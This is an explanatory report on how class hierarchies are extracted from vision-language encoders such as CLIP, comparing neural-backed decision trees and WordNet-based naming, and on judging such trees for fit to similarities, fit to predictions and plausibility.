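# Extracting the class hierarchy a vision-language model has learned, and judging whether it is faithful

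## Image-text encoders, class trees and three ways to judge them

An image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. In that space, a photograph of a dog should be closer to the sentence "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a ship". The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Image-text encoders are one kind of vision-language model, a term that now also covers chatbots that accept pictures. Many of those chatbots contain an image-text encoder as their visual part.

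CLIP is trained on pictures with captions, and its training objective doesn't specify that dogs and cats are both mammals. Even so, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that earlier studies have repeatedly found a hierarchy in its vectors that resembles the human one, and that no full theory explains why. One way to look for that hierarchy is to take a vector for each of a chosen set of classes, treat each class as its own group, and repeatedly merge the two closest groups until only one remains. This produces a tree with the chosen classes, called leaf classes, at the bottom. Researchers read the tree as the class hierarchy the model has learned, but how well that reading holds depends on what they check the tree against.

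### Training on pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and first had a network predict the words of each caption. It learned slowly, so they switched to contrastive training, which gives the network the easier task of matching each caption to its picture.

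A batch might contain three pictures, of a dog, a ship and a frog, with their captions. The two networks produce three image vectors and three text vectors, which form nine image-text pairings, three right and six wrong. Training adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the right pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each training step involved about a billion pairings, nearly all wrong.

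Similarity here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For each picture, CLIP's loss function multiplies the similarities to all captions in the batch by a learned factor, then turns them into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is higher when the true caption gets a lower probability. The same calculation is done for each caption across all pictures, and the two losses are averaged.

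*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, a later encoder whose training replaces the softmax with a loss that treats each image-text pairing as a separate yes-or-no problem. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added caption writing and self-supervised tasks to the training, and its encoders beat the original SigLIP at every model size. None of these training objectives includes a class tree.

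### Class vectors and direct prediction

CLIP can sort pictures into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", encodes the sentences and the picture, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. This is usually called zero-shot classification. This report calls it direct prediction because it compares the picture with every leaf class at once, without using a tree. The best CLIP model in the 2021 paper reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

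The sentence around the class name affects classification accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues therefore encoded each class in 80 different sentences and averaged the vectors. Together, the basic template and this averaging raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five percentage points.

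An averaged vector of this kind is a class centroid, a single point that represents a whole class. Averaging the vectors of the class's images gives another centroid for the same class, which may point in a different direction. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extract class trees from thirteen encoders, using centroids built from images, from text and from both. One encoder can therefore yield several trees over the same classes, so "the model's hierarchy" means the hierarchy of a particular set of centroids.

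The leaf classes usually come from one of four image collections. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures in 100 classes, which its makers grouped into 20 superclasses. CUB-200-2011, which Caltech distributes, has 11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird. ImageNet is the largest of the four. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers chose its thousand classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which lets all of them serve as leaves. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, so many leaves in an ImageNet tree are breeds of dog.

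Here, "ancestor" means an ancestor in WordNet, the lexical database that supplied ImageNet's classes. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes how the database groups English words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, and links the nouns by the relation "is a kind of", so a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. Researchers use WordNet to compare an extracted tree with a human taxonomy and to name the tree's inner nodes. WordNet also influenced CLIP's training data, because Radford and colleagues added its entries to the search terms they used to collect training pairs, but the loss does not use the links between entries.

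### From vectors to a tree

Agglomerative clustering builds the tree from the bottom up. Each leaf class starts as its own group. The algorithm merges the two closest groups and repeats until one group is left. With n leaf classes, this takes n − 1 merges. Each merge becomes an inner node with two children, so the ten CIFAR-10 classes give nine inner nodes.

The distance used to decide which two classes are closest is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and grows with the angle between them. Comparing groups also requires a rule, called the linkage. Single linkage takes the shortest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, complete linkage takes the longest, and average linkage takes the mean over all pairs. *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) notes that average linkage works with any distance and that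 practitioners often count it among the best choices, whereas some popular alternatives, such as Ward's method, are closely tied to ordinary straight-line distance. Average linkage is therefore well suited to cosine distance, and Schwalbe and colleagues use the two together.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose three invented classes, A, B and C, are represented by unit vectors in a plane at angles of 0, 30 and 65 degrees.

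| Pair | Angle between them | Cosine distance | Height at which the tree joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30° | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| B and C | 35° | 0.181 | 0.379 |
| A and C | 65° | 0.577 | 0.379 |

A and B are the closest pair, so they merge first, at distance 0.134. C then joins them at 0.379, the mean of its distances to the two (0.577 and 0.181). *Performance Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms* (2026) explains that these linkage distances are called merge heights, and that cutting the tree at a chosen height yields flat groups. A cut at 0.2 leaves A and B together and C alone.

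The last two columns of the table differ. B is much nearer to C than A is, but both pairs have the same height in the tree, so the tree overstates the distance between B and C and understates the distance between A and C. The height also depends on the linkage. C would join at 0.181 under single linkage and at 0.577 under complete linkage.

Clustering also returns a tree for any input, so an extracted tree is no evidence that the encoder has learned a hierarchy. For example, three vectors at right angles to one another have no hierarchy, since every pair lies at distance 1. The algorithm will still merge two of them first, by whatever rule it uses to break ties, and the branching diagram will look just like the one for A, B and C. Only the merge heights, both equal to 1, reveal the lack of hierarchy.

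### What people want the tree for

One use of a class tree is to find unintended groupings, which accuracy figures would not reveal. Schwalbe and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that groups man and woman mainly by hair rather than under "person". They also show a real tree from SigLIP, built over the CIFAR-10 classes from images alone, in which bird and deer are grouped together.

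In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) read class trees off the weights of ordinary image classifiers. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and showed it pictures of seashores, a class that was not in its training data. The network sent 88% of the pictures down a branch that the researchers described as "vehicle with blue context". The pictures contained no vehicles, so the network was evidently relying on the water.

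A tree can also explain single predictions. Instead of just the answer "cat", the user sees a path such as animal, mammal, cat, and can notice where it goes wrong. Wan and colleagues tested this with a survey in which people saw three pictures, one of them misclassified, and had to pick out the misclassified one from the explanations, without seeing the final answer. With paths through the tree, 237 of 600 responses found the error. With class probabilities and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction, 87 of 600 did. Picking at random would find about 200, so the paths did much better than the alternative mainly because the alternative did far worse than chance. The task was also made harder because the survey hid the last fork, where about 37% of the errors occurred.

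Researchers can also compare models by their trees. Wan and colleagues did this with two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The more accurate model's tree (97.62%) separated all the animals from all the vehicles, while the less accurate model's tree (93.64%) grouped airplane, cat and frog together. They took this as a sign that better models have more sensible trees. Two networks are weak evidence for that, but they show that models only four points apart in accuracy can organise the same ten classes quite differently.

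All of these uses assume that the tree reflects how the encoder arranges its classes. A strange grouping is a false alarm if it comes from the clustering method instead.

### Three questions to ask of a tree

There are three different things one might check.

- Fit to similarities: do classes that lie close together in the encoder's space meet low in the tree, and distant ones high up?
- Fit to predictions: if one uses the tree as a classifier, sending each picture from the root down to a leaf, does it return the same class as direct prediction?
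- Plausibility: does the tree match a taxonomy made by people?

A tree can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another. Wan and colleagues give the standard example. In WordNet, a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane because birds and cats are animals, but in photographs a bird may look more like a plane because both appear against the sky. They use this example to argue for building trees from models rather than from dictionaries, but do not measure whether it holds.

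Suppose the three invented vectors A, B and C stand for airplane, bird and cat. Clustering merges bird with airplane first, which matches their similarities but is not a plausible grouping. Redrawing the tree so that bird and cat merge first and airplane joins at the top would make it plausible, but the tree would then misdescribe the encoder, which places bird nearer to airplane than to cat.

The two trees can fit the model's predictions equally well even though one has its merges in the wrong order. Suppose, for simplicity, that every picture lands exactly on the vector of its own class, and that each merged pair gets the direction halfway between its members. In the redrawn tree, the bird-cat group then points at 47.5 degrees. A picture of a bird, at 30 degrees, is 17.5 degrees from that group and 30 degrees from airplane, so it goes to the group and from there to bird. Pictures of cats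 and airplanes also reach the right leaf. The tree that clustering produced gets all three right as well, so both trees agree perfectly with direct prediction.

The opposite mismatch can occur because real pictures scatter around their class vectors. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a class at the edge of its group can lie closer to a neighbouring group's vector than to its own group's. A tree built from the model's similarities can then assign a picture to a different class than the model does.

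Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a more general form of this distinction for explanations of AI systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

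Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness is hard to apply to class trees because direct prediction has no stages. The model compares the encoder's output with all the leaf classes at once and never chooses between "animal" and "vehicle". A tree therefore cannot be a literal record of the reasoning. A tree fit to similarities can summarise the geometry that the comparison uses, and a tree fit to predictions can imitate the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg call successful imitation fidelity, and they would treat it as a matter of degree, since any simplified account of a model will differ from the model somewhere.

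They also insist that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct labels, because a good explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. This rules out the common shortcut of comparing the tree's accuracy with that of direct prediction. If both are right on 80% of pictures, they may still disagree on as many as 40%, each failing where the other succeeds.

Judging plausibility needs a human reference, but that reference is less reliable than it looks. CIFAR-100 puts mushrooms under "fruit and vegetables" and bears under "large carnivores", and Krizhevsky concedes on the dataset's page that neither is quite right. An extracted tree that separated mushrooms from pears would score lower against those superclasses, even though the separation is biologically correct.

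## Neural-backed decision trees: a class tree read from a classifier's weights

In *NBDT*, Wan and colleagues introduced the method of clustering a trained network's classes into a tree and predicting through that tree. They applied it to ordinary image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes and no text encoder. Schwalbe and colleagues later applied it to CLIP and similar models.

Wan and colleagues wanted a classifier as readable as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of small choices that a person can check one by one. But decision trees do badly on images. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language account of the work, reports that they trail neural networks by up to 40 percentage points on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The team therefore kept the neural network and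 replaced only its last step with a tree. They call the result a neural-backed decision tree.

### From the last layer to a tree

Most of an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a feature vector x. The last layer holds one row of weights, w_k, for each class k. The network scores each class by the inner product ⟨w_k, x⟩ and picks the class with the highest score. A row of weights has the same role as an encoded sentence in CLIP's direct prediction, except that an inner product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them.

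To build the tree, Wan and colleagues scale every row of the weight matrix to length 1 and run agglomerative clustering on the rows, without using any images. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that this clustering uses Euclidean distance, while theirs uses cosine distance. The choice doesn't affect which two individual classes are closest, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v) for unit vectors. It can affect later merges, when the algorithm compares groups of classes.

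Each leaf of the finished tree keeps its original row of weights. Each inner node i gets the mean of the rows of all the leaves below it, a set written L(i):

n_i = (1/|L(i)|) Σ w_k, summed over the leaves k in L(i)

Since the inner product is linear, an inner node's score for a picture is the average of its leaves' scores. If "cat" scores 6 and "dog" scores 4, the node above them scores 5.

The simplest tree has a root with every class directly below it. Wan and colleagues explain that choosing the best child of that root is the same calculation as the ordinary last layer. A deeper tree uses the same weights and features, but chooses between group averages before it reaches the individual classes. Its answers can differ from the network's because the class with the highest score may be in a group with a low average.

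### Hard traversal and soft inference

At each inner node, a softmax turns the children's scores into probabilities. If C(i) is the set of children of node i, the probability of moving from i to its child j is

p(j | i) = exp⟨n_j, x⟩ / Σ exp⟨n_c, x⟩, summed over the children c in C(i)

There are two ways to get from these probabilities to a class. Hard traversal starts at the root, moves to the more probable child, and repeats until it reaches a leaf. Soft inference computes the probabilities at every node, including those that hard traversal would never visit, and multiplies them along each path:

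p(k) = Π p(C_k(i) | i), multiplied over the inner nodes i on the path from the root to leaf k

Here C_k(i) is the child of i on the path to k. The prediction is the leaf with the largest product. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this with earlier neural trees, which follow only one child at each node.

Soft inference can recover from a mistake near the root. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the root gives the animal branch 0.45 and the vehicle branch 0.55. Within the animal branch, cat gets 0.9 and frog gets 0.1. Within the vehicle branch, ship and truck get 0.5 each. Hard traversal takes the vehicle branch and can't return to the animal branch. Under soft inference, cat gets 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, while ship and truck get 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 each, so cat wins because the confident split between cat and frog outweighs the small error at the root.

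Recovery is impossible if the wrong branch is a single leaf with a probability above one half. If the root had split the animals from a single class, "truck", and given "truck" 0.55, no animal could have received more than 0.45. More generally, suppose the root gives probability q to a wrong branch with m leaves. The most probable of those leaves gets at least q/m, and the correct leaf gets at most 1 − q. Recovery therefore requires q < m/(m + 1), which is one half for a single leaf, two thirds for two leaves and 0.9 for nine. A mistake near the root is thus harder to recover from when the wrong branch is a single class than when it is a large group, even if the branch gets the same probability in both cases.

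### Accuracy without extra training

Wan and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on ResNet18, a standard image classifier of modest size. The figures below come from networks trained in the ordinary way, so the tree only changes how their existing weights are used.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Hard traversal | Soft inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.32% | 94.38% |
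| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 57.63% | 61.93% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 39.57% | 45.51% |

With ten classes, using the tree barely reduces accuracy. With a hundred, hard traversal lowers accuracy by 18 points, and with two hundred by nearly 25. Soft inference recovers about a quarter of the loss on the two larger datasets, so most of the errors are not narrow ones like the one in the cat example.

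Longer paths explain only a small part of this. In a balanced binary tree, ten classes lie three or four decisions from the root and a hundred classes lie about seven. If the decisions were equally reliable in both trees, the loss on CIFAR-100 should be roughly twice the loss on CIFAR-10, but it is 28 times as large. The individual decisions must therefore be much less reliable on CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which optimizes the network to separate the classes but not the averages of groups of classes.

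Schwalbe and colleagues measure faithfulness by dividing the tree's accuracy by the network's, an idea they credit to Wan and colleagues. The tree and the network can have similar accuracies and still give different answers, but they must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies of hard traversal and the original network differ by 18 percentage points, so the two must give different answers for at least 18% of the pictures. Wan and colleagues report only accuracies, so the actual rate of disagreement is unknown.

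An agreement of at most 82% is low for something meant to explain a model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that even 90% agreement is too little to earn trust, because a user can't tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

### Training the network to suit the tree

To close the gap, Wan and colleagues add a second term to the training loss, which they call the tree supervision loss. The total is

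L = β · CE(network's class probabilities, label) + ω · CE(tree's path products, label)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which for a single picture is −log of the probability given to the correct class. The first term is the usual loss of an image classifier. The second applies the same penalty to the probabilities from soft inference. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the second term adds up a penalty for every decision on the correct path. For a picture of a horse, training raises the probability of "animal" at the root as well as "horse" at the end.

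The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training. Early on, the class rows are close to random, so their averages mean little and a strong tree term would slow learning.

With this loss, the accuracy of soft inference on CIFAR-100 rises from 61.93% to 77.09%, above the original network's 75.92%. On TinyImageNet, it reaches 64.23% in the paper's main results and 63.77% in its appendix. Both figures are within half a point of the original network's accuracy and more than 18 points above the untrained tree's.

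The loss comes in a soft version, described above, and a hard version that trains each node separately to choose the right child. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues remark in the documentation for their *Neural-Backed Decision Trees* software that, "oddly enough", the soft version gave the best results for both hard traversal and soft inference. With WideResNet, a larger classifier, hard traversal then reaches 82.21% on CIFAR-100 and soft inference 82.87%. Once training has made the individual decisions reliable, soft inference has few mistakes left to correct.

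### Which network the trained tree explains

The higher accuracy comes from a different network than the one that produced the tree. Wan and colleagues train a classifier, cluster its last layer into a tree, and then train again with that tree in the loss. According to their documentation, they fine-tuned the WideResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from existing weights, but trained from scratch wherever they could reproduce the baseline accuracy. The networks trained from scratch never shared weights with the ones that produced their trees. The tree's shape stays fixed during the second round of training, so it reflects how the first network's classes clustered, and the second network learns to fit it.

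Training with the tree loss also improves the accuracy of the ordinary last layer by up to about two percentage points. Some of the tree's apparent advantage over the original network therefore comes from better features, which the new network can use without the tree.

A good reply to this is that Wan and colleagues don't need the tree to explain the original network if they use the new one in its place, with the tree producing the actual predictions. The path is then part of the computation that led to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other, and at least two things need testing here. Under soft inference, the calculation compares many paths, so showing only the winning one leaves out why the others lost. And even if the decisions are real, the features behind a decision labelled "animal" may have little to do with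 animals.

High accuracy after training isn't evidence that the tree has a sensible shape either. To see why, consider a variant of the method in which each inner node's score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its leaves' scores, instead of their average. When soft inference multiplies the probabilities down a path, each numerator then cancels the next denominator, leaving exactly the leaf's ordinary softmax probability. This holds for any tree, including one that pairs frogs with trucks, so a tree can reproduce every prediction of a network without showing how the network groups its classes.

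Experiments with random trees suggest the same, at least for easy datasets. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) put a class tree on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. Each inner node chooses a child by comparing the image with short phrases such as "whisker pads", and training adjusts each phrase's weight. The model predicts by soft inference, with an extra learned factor for each leaf. They built the tree in three ways: by clustering random vectors, by clustering the weights of a trained last layer as Wan and colleagues do, and by clustering the average CLIP image vector of each class.

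| Dataset | Random tree | Tree from weights | Tree from CLIP image vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.82% | 91.00% | 92.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.97% | 71.13% | 72.16% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 81.53% | 82.28% | 85.44% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 60.44% | 66.24% | 65.79% |

Wang and Paschke stress that the random tree always scores lowest, and conclude that a coherent hierarchy matters. The bird results clearly support this. On CIFAR-10, though, a random tree comes within 0.2 points of one built from the classifier's weights, so the two are hard to distinguish by accuracy. The trees in this comparison were also shallow, with only four inner nodes after pruning, which limits how much a bad grouping can lower accuracy.

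Wang and Paschke also removed the phrases and had each node use CLIP's image vectors directly, which makes the design similar to a neural-backed decision tree. The tree's accuracy was then 94.67% on CIFAR-10 and 72.14% on the birds, compared with 94.75% and 72.40% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same vectors. A tree with trainable decisions can therefore be nearly as accurate as a linear classifier, even when the encoder stays fixed.

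The figures from before the extra training are the relevant ones for judging what an existing network has learned, because they describe the tree together with the weights it was read from.

### Naming the nodes and testing the names

Clustering produces inner nodes without names, so Wan and colleagues name each node after the most specific WordNet concept that covers all the classes below it (their lowest common ancestor). Their demonstration program shows the path to "cat" in a CIFAR-10 tree as animal, chordate, carnivore, cat.

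The procedure uses only the class names, so it would give the same result for any network that grouped those classes together. It also works badly for mixed groups. The less accurate of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier put airplane, cat and frog under one node, and the most specific WordNet concept that covers all three is "whole", which applies to nearly any physical object. WordNet sorts nouns by the kind of thing they name, so it can't label a group by a shared colour or background. Wan and colleagues could find WordNet names for every node in their CIFAR-10 trees, but only for some of the nodes in an ImageNet tree.

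A WordNet name is therefore a guess about what the node does, and Wan and colleagues devised a four-step test for it.

1. Propose a meaning for the node, for example that it separates animals from vehicles.
2. Collect pictures of classes that the network never saw in training but that the proposed meaning covers. An elephant, for instance, should count as an animal.
3. Send the pictures through the node and record which child each one goes to.
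4. Compute the share that went to the expected child. If it is low, try another meaning.

The test needs unseen classes because the network has already learned where to send cats and horses. Its success with those might reflect ten memorised classes and no general notion of an animal. The animal-vehicle reading of the WideResNet tree's root passed the test, since unseen animals mostly went to one side and unseen vehicles to the other.

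The demonstration program in the documentation classifies a zebra, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, as animal (99.31%), then ungulate (99.25%), then horse (99.62%). It classifies a bear as animal, chordate, carnivore and finally dog. Both final answers are wrong because the tree's ten leaves include neither zebra nor bear, but every earlier step is right. The zebra's percentages don't show which step is wrong, and multiplied together they give horse a probability of 98%.

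The WordNet name doesn't fit the seashore pictures mentioned earlier, since a seashore is neither an animal nor a vehicle. "Vehicle with blue context" is a reasonable reading of the branch that most of them took, but Wan and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the result. The pictures also share a flat horizon and large areas with little texture, so the node could be responding to those instead. Telling these explanations apart would require a second test, with seashores at sunset and blue pictures that have no horizon.

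Wan and colleagues also sent pictures of teddy bears through the tree. These raise a different problem, because the expected answer depends on how the hypothesis is worded. WordNet classes a teddy bear as a toy, so a node that sends it to the animals is wrong if "animal" means a living creature but right if it means something with a furry face. The test scores a description of the node, and two descriptions that predict the same branches for elephants and buses can predict different ones for toys.

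This test checks the network's behaviour, which a comparison with WordNet's own tree does not. It can show that a node's name predicts where the network sends pictures, but not whether the node belongs in the tree, since a node in a badly chosen tree could also have a clear, testable meaning.

### What the user study measured

In the survey described earlier, paths through the tree helped people spot misclassified pictures better than class probabilities or saliency maps did. Wan and colleagues took this kind of task from earlier research on whether explanations help people notice a model's serious mistakes.

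Saliency maps are a weak baseline for the tree. Wan and colleagues show two pictures of grebes, a kind of water bird, with almost identical saliency maps. Both maps highlight the bird, but the classifier got one species right and the other wrong. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) tested visual explanations by asking people to guess which wrong label a classifier had given to a picture. In one experiment, people who saw the explanations were right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw none. A method can therefore beat saliency maps without being better than no explanation at all, so the fairest comparison for the tree's 237 correct responses out of 600 is the 200 or so expected from guessing.

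*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which supplied the task, also gives reason for caution. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation varied. People who could see the model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out what was odd about the apartment, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from it. How well people spot errors thus depends partly on how much they have to read, which gives a four-word path an advantage whether or not it is accurate.

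Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as a measure of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot errors very well by looking for highlighted punctuation, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Similarly, if misclassified pictures tend to take strange paths through a class tree, the paths could help people catch more mistakes even if the original network never grouped its classes that way.

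Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement for such indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. For class trees, researchers can at least easily count how often the tree and the network choose the same class, which the 600 survey responses do not measure.

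## Extracting and naming a class tree from an image-text encoder

Wan and colleagues built their trees from a classifier's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. An image-text encoder has no such layer, because users choose the classes. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore compute a vector for each class from pictures, text or both, and build the tree from those vectors. Their method developed from a simpler one that Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues tested on CLIP in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024).

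For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the newer algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute one vector for each class.
2. Merge the two closest groups, using cosine distance and average linkage, and repeat until one group is left.
3. Give each of the nine inner nodes a vector of its own, the mean of its two children's vectors, rescaled to length 1.
4. Give each inner node a different name from WordNet, so that the names' text vectors lie as close as possible to the nodes' vectors.

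The encoder itself stays the same throughout.

### One vector per class

When the tree is built from images, each class vector is the average of the encoder's outputs for that class's training images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 of these per class, and the average needs more than a handful. When Keser and colleagues built trees from one image per class using ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, hard traversal found the right class for 64% of the test images. Accuracy was 80% with ten images per class and 92% with text instead of images.

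With text, the result depends on the wording, which can matter much more to the tree than to direct prediction. Keser and colleagues first used bare class names, such as "cat", with a smaller version of CLIP called ResNet-50, and hard traversal was right 46% of the time. Changing the text to "a photo of a cat" raised this to 67%, while the accuracy of direct prediction barely moved, from 70% to 69%.

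Schwalbe and colleagues write several sentences for each class and average their vectors. They put "a photo of a" before each WordNet synonym, then add one sentence that lists all the synonyms and another that uses WordNet's definition in place of the name. For CIFAR-10's "automobile", this gives "a photo of a motorcar", "a photo of a motor vehicle with four wheels" and the less helpful "a photo of a machine". A third option is to average the text vector with the image vector.

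They also tried descriptions written by a language model, Llama 3. They asked it for features that would help someone recognise an object in a photo. The prompt included sample answers for a lemur and a television, along with WordNet's synonyms and definition so that the model would describe the right sense of the word. For "kitty", it listed whiskers, pointed ears, retractable claws and a love of napping.

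Using these lists of features alone gave the worst results, with significantly less accurate direct prediction and less plausible trees. WordNet's text alone did slightly better than the text and features combined, so Schwalbe and colleagues used it for every dataset except the birds of CUB-200, where they used both. Their explanation is that different concepts can share the same visual features. Whiskers, pointed ears and fur fit a fox about as well as a cat, whereas a synonym or definition identifies the animal.

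However, definitions usually begin with a wider category. WordNet calls an automobile a motor vehicle and a truck an automotive vehicle, so some of the human taxonomy gets into the class vectors before clustering. If a text tree puts automobile next to truck, that is therefore weaker evidence about what the encoder learned from captions than the same grouping in a tree built from names alone. The comparison of wordings covered WordNet's text, Llama 3's text and the two combined, but not names without definitions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

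### Nine merges and nine parent vectors

Schwalbe and colleagues cluster the classes with scikit-learn's *AgglomerativeClustering*. The clustering uses only the distances between classes, so the parent vectors from step 3 do not affect it. Those vectors come afterwards and are used to name the nodes and to classify pictures with the tree. The merges and the parent vectors summarize the same ten class vectors separately, so they can disagree slightly.

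In the earlier example, the invented classes A, B and C point at 0, 30 and 65 degrees. A and B merge first, and their parent points at 15 degrees. Average linkage puts C at a distance of 0.379 from the pair, which is the mean of its cosine distances to A and B, but C's cosine distance to the parent vector is 0.357.

The root's vector is the mean of its two children's vectors, which puts it at 40 degrees, halfway between 15 and 65. Wan and colleagues' rule, which averages all the leaves below a node, would put it at about 32 degrees. The results differ because C counts for half of the root under the newer rule, while A and B count for roughly a quarter each. The weights can be much more uneven in a lopsided tree. A class that joins at the last merge makes up half of the root's vector and a class at the bottom of a long chain contributes almost nothing, so the root's name mostly describes the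 classes that joined last.

The choice of distance and linkage is also less settled than the four steps suggest. Keser and colleagues compared several settings on CIFAR-10 and found that Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, worked best with complete linkage. They had not cross-validated this result and offered it only as a guide. Two years later, Schwalbe and colleagues used cosine distance and average linkage because CLIP's training uses cosine similarity. That is a good reason to use cosine distance, but it doesn't support the choice of average linkage, since CLIP's training doesn't compare groups of classes.

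### When one point per class is too little

The method assumes that a single point can represent a class, which fails if the embeddings of the class's images form two clusters instead of one compact one. Suppose half of a class's image embeddings point at 0 degrees and the other half at 80. Their average points at 40 degrees, where the class has no images. If another class's embeddings are centered on 40 degrees, both classes get the same vector, and the algorithm merges them first, at distance zero.

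Averaging each class to a point also hides how widely its pictures are scattered. Keser and colleagues list differences in this spread among the reasons a tree and direct prediction can give different answers. Step 3 then assumes that a point can represent a group too, and places "animal" at the midpoint of whatever lies below it. Keser and colleagues similarly assumed that subclasses lie evenly around their parent. They conceded that this generally doesn't hold, but kept it as a workable simplification.

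The method also assumes that classes with close vectors are related. Keser and colleagues use frog, cat, dog and horse to show how this can mislead. Grouping them by biology separates the frog from the three mammals, while grouping them by the usual background of their pictures might put cat and dog together because people photograph both indoors. Cat and dog end up close either way, so the distance between them doesn't show whether biology or background is responsible. Using text doesn't prevent this, because things that appear in similar scenes also tend to appear in similar captions. A better check would be to replace the image backgrounds, recompute the class vectors and see whether the tree changes.

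Even when closeness reflects meaning, it is the wrong kind of relation for a taxonomy, because closeness is symmetric and "is a kind of" runs in only one direction. The midpoint between cat and dog resembles both, but nothing in the geometry makes it a category that contains them. The person looking at the tree interprets it that way, with help from the names.

### One name per node

Wan and colleagues name a node after its leaves' common ancestor in WordNet, whereas Schwalbe and colleagues use the encoder to choose the name. They embed WordNet's nouns and adjectives as text, as they do the class descriptions, and look for entries whose vectors are close to the node's. In principle, this can reveal a background or colour that the node's classes share.

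Keser and colleagues had already named nodes by their vectors, but took the candidate names from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. For each leaf, they collected the concepts linked to it by relations such as "is a", "has a", "part of" and "made of". They then pooled these concepts for all the leaves under a node and chose the one closest to the node's vector. They deliberately kept the relations broad so that a name like "indoor" could be chosen over "mammal" if it described the group better.

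Choosing the closest name for each node separately can give several nodes the same name. This is likely in a tree because a node and its parent share most of their leaves and often have similar vectors. Schwalbe and colleagues avoid duplicates by assigning all the names at once, with each name used at most once. They choose the assignment that minimizes the total distance between the nodes' vectors and the vectors of their assigned names, which is a linear sum assignment problem.

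The costs below come from an example in SciPy's documentation. The labels are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Node | "mammal" | "animal" | "thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six animals | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The four mammals | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| All ten classes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

"Animal" is the best-fitting name for both of the first two nodes. It fits the node above the four mammals better, with a penalty of 0, but if that node gets the name, the lowest possible total is 6. The best assignment names that node "mammal" for a penalty of 2, the node above the six animals "animal" for 1, and the root "thing" for 2, which makes 5.

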